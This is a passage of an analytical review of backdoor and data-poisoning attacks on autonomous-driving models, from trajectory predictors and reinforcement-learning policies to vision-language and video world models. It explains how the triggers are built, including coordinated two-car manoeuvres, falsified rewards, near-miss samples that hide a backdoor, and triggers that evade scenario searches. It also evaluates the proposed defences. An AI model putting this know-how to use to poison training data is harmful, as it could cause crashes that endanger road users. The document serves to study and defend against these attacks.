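After smoothing, the attack still succeeded in 88% of cases, so Pourkeshavarz and colleagues conclude that smoothing is not an effective defence. But the poisoned model's error on normal inputs also nearly tripled, and the trigger added only 0.8 metres of error instead of 2.9. A developer who smoothed the data would have a visibly inaccurate model and a reason to investigate. The supplement attributes most of the damage to smoothing itself, but smoothing clean data raised the error by only 12 centimetres.

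### How the two attacks compare

| | Messaoud and colleagues | Pourkeshavarz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | Alters 5 to 30% of the examples, including the futures | Alters 5% in the main tests, and keeps the true futures |
| Knowledge of models | None needed | A surrogate for the optimised attack |
| What an inspector would find | A future that doesn't fit the scene | Plausible traffic followed by the true future |
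| Dependence on the developer's model | Tested on one predictor in 2023 | Works on other designs, with a lower success rate |

A person looking at plotted trajectories could probably spot the first kind of poison but might accept the second. Checking the data against the original sensor recordings could expose both, because a false future contradicts where the target car went, and an inserted vehicle will be missing from the camera images. This check works only if the developer has recordings that the attacker could not alter. Neither Messaoud and colleagues (2023) nor *IMPOSITION* tested it.

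In both of those studies, the researchers also evaluated only the forecasts. They didn't connect a poisoned predictor to a planner, so they didn't measure how often the trigger would cause hard braking or a crash.

### A defence from 2025, and no independent replication

*Manipulating Trajectory Prediction Models with Backdoors* (2025), the journal version by Messaoud and colleagues, extends the attack to a second predictor, Wayformer, and a second dataset, Argoverse 2. Poisoning 5% of the training samples was again enough. The new results make it less likely that the original result was specific to AutoBot or nuScenes, but they come from the same group. As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication of either attack. Newer work such as *BadDreamer* (2026) instead uses visual triggers in models that generate future video.

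The journal version also introduces a defence that works while the vehicle is driving. The defence calculates how strongly each nearby vehicle influences the forecast for the target car and removes any vehicle whose influence is unusually high. Messaoud and colleagues report that this neutralises the triggers without reducing accuracy on clean data.

The same rule could remove a vehicle that matters, such as a car braking hard just in front of the target. Such moments are rare, so the average error on clean data could stay almost unchanged even if the defence made those forecasts much worse, just as it does when a backdoor has a rare trigger. A useful test would measure the error separately in scenes where one vehicle should dominate the forecast. It should also include an attacker who knows about the defence and spreads the trigger over several vehicles so that none stands out.

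## Backdoors planted in driving policies

A driving policy is a model that chooses the ego vehicle's actions, such as steering and throttle. An attacker who poisons its training data can pair a trigger directly with a harmful action, such as a sudden left turn. A backdoor in a trajectory predictor is less direct because it produces a false forecast, which the planner may or may not turn into a dangerous manoeuvre.

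Most of the studies so far use reinforcement learning. Each training record contains a state $s_t$ (what the vehicle observed), an action $a_t$ and a reward $r_t$. The policy learns to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that gives later rewards less weight. In the MetaDrive simulator, a vehicle earns points for progress and loses 10 for leaving the road. If the data contained a swerve off the road with its true reward, the policy would learn to avoid swerving. The attacker therefore falsifies the reward as well as the action.

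### One car as the trigger

The idea of using another car's driving as a trigger goes back at least to 2020, when Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, in *Stop-and-Go*, attacked a controller that prevents traffic jams by adjusting the speed of one autonomous car. Their trigger was a particular combination of speeds and positions that a driver in front could create. The poisoned controller then accelerated into that driver's car, so that the driver could make an insurance claim. The poisoning reduced the controller's total reward in normal traffic by at most 1%.

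*Don't Watch Me* (Yu and Liu, 2022) uses a sequence of movements as the trigger. In one version, the attacker starts 30 to 60 metres ahead in the lane to the right, moves into the ego vehicle's lane while accelerating to 25 m/s, holds that speed briefly, then moves back and slows to 20 m/s. For a limited time after this manoeuvre, a falsified training reward favours crashing and tailgating. Yu and Liu report that the attack worked more than 98.5% of the time and changed normal performance by at most 3.1%. However, their attacker controls the whole training process, not just some of the data.

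### Two cars as the trigger

In September 2025, Chen and colleagues described their attack as the first practical trajectory-based backdoor against end-to-end driving systems. Its main advances over earlier work are that the trigger requires two coordinated cars and that the attacker tampers only with the dataset. The policies learn by offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed set of recorded drives, so a developer who downloads and trains on the poisoned set plants the backdoor unknowingly.

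The attack needs more access than labelling usually gives, although Chen and colleagues present the attacker as a malicious annotator. Annotators mark other road users in recordings, while the vehicle logs its own steering and throttle and the developer normally defines the reward. This attacker also adds new drives made in a simulator. A company that supplies complete datasets could do all this more easily than one that only labels them.

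The attacker defines the trigger in signal temporal logic, the same language that Zeng and colleagues used to fix the timing of their attacks. For two cars, the rule has the form

$$\mathbf{F}_{[t_1,\,t_1']}\,(\text{car 1 in } R_1)\ \wedge\ \mathbf{F}_{[t_2,\,t_2']}\,(\text{car 2 in } R_2).$$

$\mathbf{F}$ again means "at some time in this interval", $\wedge$ means "and", and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are small squares on the road. If the squares are just ahead of the ego vehicle in the lanes on either side, and the two time intervals are the same, both cars have to pass the ego vehicle together.

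The attacker generates the paths in a simulator rather than computing them directly. Simple driver models control the two cars, following lanes, keeping safe distances, overtaking or braking. A program then scores the resulting paths against the rule. The score is positive if the paths satisfy the rule, and becomes more negative the further they are from satisfying it. If the score is negative, the program randomly changes the cars' starting positions and speeds and tries again. The driving looks natural because the driver models would behave the same way in ordinary traffic.

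Once a pair of paths satisfies the rule, the attacker records what the ego vehicle observes during the manoeuvre. The attacker then replaces the ego vehicle's action with the harmful one and sets the reward to half the maximum final reward.

### Results with 10% of the data poisoned

The tests used three triggers. In the simplest, two cars pass the ego vehicle at the same time, one on each side. In the other two, one car overtakes the ego vehicle and moves in front of it, while a second car either passes on the other side or brakes suddenly ahead on the left. The harmful action in the main tests was a sudden left turn.

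The table gives the share of missions that failed, meaning that the ego vehicle did not reach its destination safely. Each figure comes from 100 drives. The last three columns show the poisoned policy without and then with the trigger:

| Task | Clean policy | Two cars pass together | One passes, one cuts in | One brakes, one cuts in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 90% |
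| Medium | 23% | 15% → 100% | 21% → 89% | 34% → 73% |
| Hard | 18% | 33% → 100% | 29% → 100% | 21% → 56% |

On the easy task, the backdoor did not noticeably raise the failure rate until the trigger appeared, and then almost every mission failed. It was more noticeable on the harder maps, which include junctions and roundabouts. On the hard task, poisoning with the simplest trigger raised the failure rate from 18% to 33% even when the trigger was absent. A developer could notice this increase by comparing the policy with one trained on clean data, but not if they have only the poisoned dataset.

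The trigger with the braking car worked least well. Chen and colleagues suggest that triggers are harder for a policy to learn when they need more intricate coordination. They also found that adding attacking cars made the backdoor less reliable when the share of poisoned data stayed the same.

The study reports no results for a clean policy facing the same trigger cars, so the traffic itself could have caused some of the failures in the table. A car that brakes suddenly ahead can cause a crash without any backdoor. Traffic is an unlikely explanation for the other two triggers, because the poisoned policy usually coped with similar traffic in the near-miss tests described below.

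The attack was weaker against two other learning methods. BCQ, another offline method, failed in 69 to 83% of missions with the simplest trigger. Behaviour cloning ignores rewards and copies the recorded actions. The trigger raised its failure rate from 33% to 90% on the easy task and from 45% to 71% on the medium one, but made no visible difference on the hard task (35% without the trigger, 31% with it). Chen and colleagues nevertheless count the attack as successful on all three methods.

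That exception matters for camera-based planners such as UniAD, which also learn mainly by imitating recorded drives, so an attacker would not have to falsify a reward. However, the study's results were least consistent for behaviour cloning.

### Near misses that keep the backdoor quiet

Chen and colleagues add to the training data trajectories that nearly match the trigger, each paired with the correct action, so that the policy doesn't swerve whenever a single car passes. They add one for each poisoned trajectory, so the 10% figure covers only about half of the data the attacker supplies.

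Without the near misses, the poisoned policy failed in 78 to 100% of missions when similar but incorrect manoeuvres took place around it, compared with at most 13% when the near misses were included. Its reward in ordinary traffic was almost the same either way, so a standard test would not have revealed the oversensitive version.

*Can We Trust Embodied Agents?* (2024) applies a similar method to language models that make driving decisions. The trigger is a whole type of scene, and the "boundary samples" are versions of that scene with a few details changed, paired with the correct decision.

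The near-miss test was fairly easy because Chen and colleagues used the same starting positions and speeds that had produced the near-miss training data. The low failure rate therefore shows that the policy learned those examples, but it is little evidence of how the policy responds to other imperfect versions of the trigger. The training data also included only paths that scored below −15, which left out those closer to satisfying the rule.

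When the researchers moved this limit to −10 to include closer misses, the failure rate with the trigger fell from 90–100% to 79–91%. An attacker who makes the trigger more precise therefore also makes it less reliable.

Chen and colleagues searched a sample of the NGSIM traffic recordings to check whether the triggers occur naturally. In 0.13% of passing events, two cars passed together closely enough to match the simplest trigger. Such events are rare in a test set, but a fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each experienced ten passing events a day would meet the trigger about 13 times a day with no attacker present. A backdoor like this could cause unexplained crashes long before anyone used it deliberately.

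### Smoothing helps against braking but not turning

Chen and colleagues tried two defences during training. One replaces each recorded action with an average over three consecutive steps. The other limits how much any example can change the policy's weights and adds noise, as in the tests on poisoned predictors. These are the failure rates when the simplest trigger appeared, across all three tasks:

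| Harmful action | No defence | Smoothed actions | Limited and noisy updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden braking | 100% | 21 to 31% | 100% |
| Sudden left turn | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The researchers suggest that smoothing fails against the turn because turning involves both steering and speed. It may also fail because averaging spreads an action out without reducing its total. If the harmful action is one step of full braking, smoothing replaces it with three steps at a third of full braking, so the vehicle loses about the same speed less abruptly and may still finish its journey. A steering command spread over three steps still turns the vehicle by about the same angle, which can take it off the road.

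If this is right, an attacker could defeat the smoothing by making the ego vehicle brake for longer. The study doesn't test such an attack or report how smoothing affects driving without the trigger.

### What these policies receive as input

Chen and colleagues' definition of an end-to-end system requires raw sensor data as input, but their own policies don't meet it. MetaDrive gives each policy a ready-made list of 259 numbers describing the ego vehicle's motion, the route ahead and the distance to nearby objects in each direction. They leave systems like UniAD to future work.

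The main policies choose an action from the current state alone, and the simulated lidar gives distances to other cars but not their speeds. Such a policy can react only to an arrangement of cars at one moment, such as one car on each side at the same distance ahead, so its trigger can't be a trajectory.

This may explain why Chen and colleagues failed to make the backdoor respond only when the two cars passed at 60 mph. They added near misses at other speeds, but the backdoor still responded from 25 to 80 mph. If the policy can't observe the speed of other cars, more near misses would not have helped.

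Yu and Liu's experiment is better evidence that a policy can learn a real trajectory as a trigger. Their policy receives the positions and speeds of nearby cars, and its recurrent network carries information from one step to the next. But its input is also a short list of numbers, not images.

### Poisoned models that use cameras

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have given a camera-based planner a backdoor that another vehicle's trajectory activates. An attacker using Chen and colleagues' method would have to film the trigger manoeuvre with several cameras or render it convincingly, then replace the ego vehicle's recorded path. The planner would also have to retain enough information about other cars' movements to distinguish the trigger from ordinary traffic.

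Camera-based driving models can learn backdoors with visual triggers. *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2024) adds a small square to camera images and replaces the correct path with one that turns, goes straight or zigzags. With too little poisoned data, the model didn't learn the trigger. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024) uses objects such as a red balloon, a football or a traffic cone as triggers. In *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the backdoor activates only when the image contains graffiti and the instructions use a particular form of language.

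These results show that image-based driving models can learn a hidden rule from poisoned data, which makes a trajectory trigger more plausible. But a model can detect a balloon in a single image, whereas it must track one or more cars over time to recognise a manoeuvre.

*BadDreamer*, from June 2026, comes closer because its trigger has to persist. It attacks VaViM, a video world model that takes four front-camera images and predicts the next four. A second network, VaVAM, plans the ego vehicle's path from VaViM's internal representation of the scene.

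The attacker adds an oncoming delivery rider in yellow to the first four images and leaves the next four, which don't show the rider, unchanged. VaViM therefore learns that a yellow rider will disappear. This leaves the recorded future intact, as does the hidden poison that Pourkeshavarz and colleagues designed for predictors. VaVAM's own training data are also clean.

With 5% of the training sequences poisoned and the rider visible in all four images, the results were:

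| Outcome | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| VaViM removes the rider from the predicted video | 18.8% | 92.5% |
| VaVAM drives on when it should give way | 17.5% | 90.3% |
| Both in the same scene | 12.5% | 86.2% |

The clean model's figures support the proposed link between the two networks. They imply that VaVAM drove on in about 66% of the scenes where VaViM mistakenly lost the rider, but in only 6% of those where the rider remained. The poisoned model seems to exploit the same dependence.

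The trigger was only partly specific. A rider in blue produced both outcomes in 24.6% of scenes, and a yellow bicycle did so in 31.4%. Near-miss training might lower these rates, but *BadDreamer* doesn't use it.

*BadDreamer* calls its attack transferable only in the sense that the backdoor spreads from VaViM to the planner trained on top of it. It doesn't test whether the backdoor would affect a planner that uses a different world model, or one such as SparseDrive that uses none. It does show that checking a planner's own training data is not enough if the planner relies on a model that someone else could have poisoned.

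The results on driving are less certain than those on video. The test is open-loop, so it includes no crashes. *BadDreamer* counts a plan as driving on if it ends at least 1.0 units ahead, but does not state the unit. If the unit is metres, even emergency braking from 10 m/s would count as driving on, because a car braking at 6 m/s² needs 8.3 metres to stop. The number of test scenes is also unclear. The paper lists 28 poisoned validation sequences for this model, but none of the three percentages matches a whole number of scenes out of 28.

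### Why a scenario search may miss the trigger

A search for dangerous traffic tries many manoeuvres, so it might activate a backdoor by chance. This is much less likely if the trigger requires two cars. Suppose a randomly chosen path has a 2% chance of putting one car in the right place at the right time. If the trigger requires only one car, 228 random trials give a 99% chance of finding it. If it requires two independent cars, the chance per trial falls to 0.02² = 0.04%, and the search needs about 11,500 trials for the same 99% chance. With three cars, it needs about 576,000.

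Most of the searches described earlier are more efficient than random trials because they use the result of each trial to improve the next. Near-miss training removes much of that advantage because the poisoned policy drives normally when only one car is in place, so the result doesn't show that the trigger is half complete.

The usual objective also leads away from the trigger, because most searches move a car towards the ego vehicle, while these two cars can stay in their own lanes and pass at a safe distance. Challenger and several other methods move only one car, so the second would have to come from ordinary traffic. If a search uses a surrogate trained only on ordinary traffic, the surrogate may not reproduce the backdoor.

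Some direct evidence comes from a simpler system, adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. In *BADControl* (USENIX Security 2026), Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues planted a backdoor by poisoning the data used to tune the controller, so that it overreacts to speed changes with a particular rhythm. In one example, the rhythm was a cycle of about 11 seconds.

The attacker drives in front of an ordinary car and repeatedly speeds up and slows down. The ordinary car matches these changes in speed, and the poisoned car behind it reacts more and more strongly until it crashes into the ordinary car. With accelerations of up to 3 m/s², the attack caused a crash in 33% of tests on one type of controller and 78% on another. With 3.5 to 5 m/s², it caused a crash every time. The same manoeuvres caused no crashes with clean controllers, a comparison that Chen and colleagues'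 study did not include.

An established tool that searches for crashes found only one crash in 30 trials against this backdoor, but that was a short search. If each trial has a 1 in 30 chance of causing a crash, 100 trials would have a 97% chance of finding at least one. The tester would then have to work out that a planted rhythm, rather than ordinary poor tuning, caused the crash.

Chen and colleagues didn't run a scenario search against their poisoned policies, so nobody knows how many trials finding their trigger would take. The trigger may be easier to find than the arithmetic suggests, because it works over a wide range of speeds. A suitable search would move two cars at once and flag any sharp turn or hard braking without a nearby hazard, even if no collision followed.
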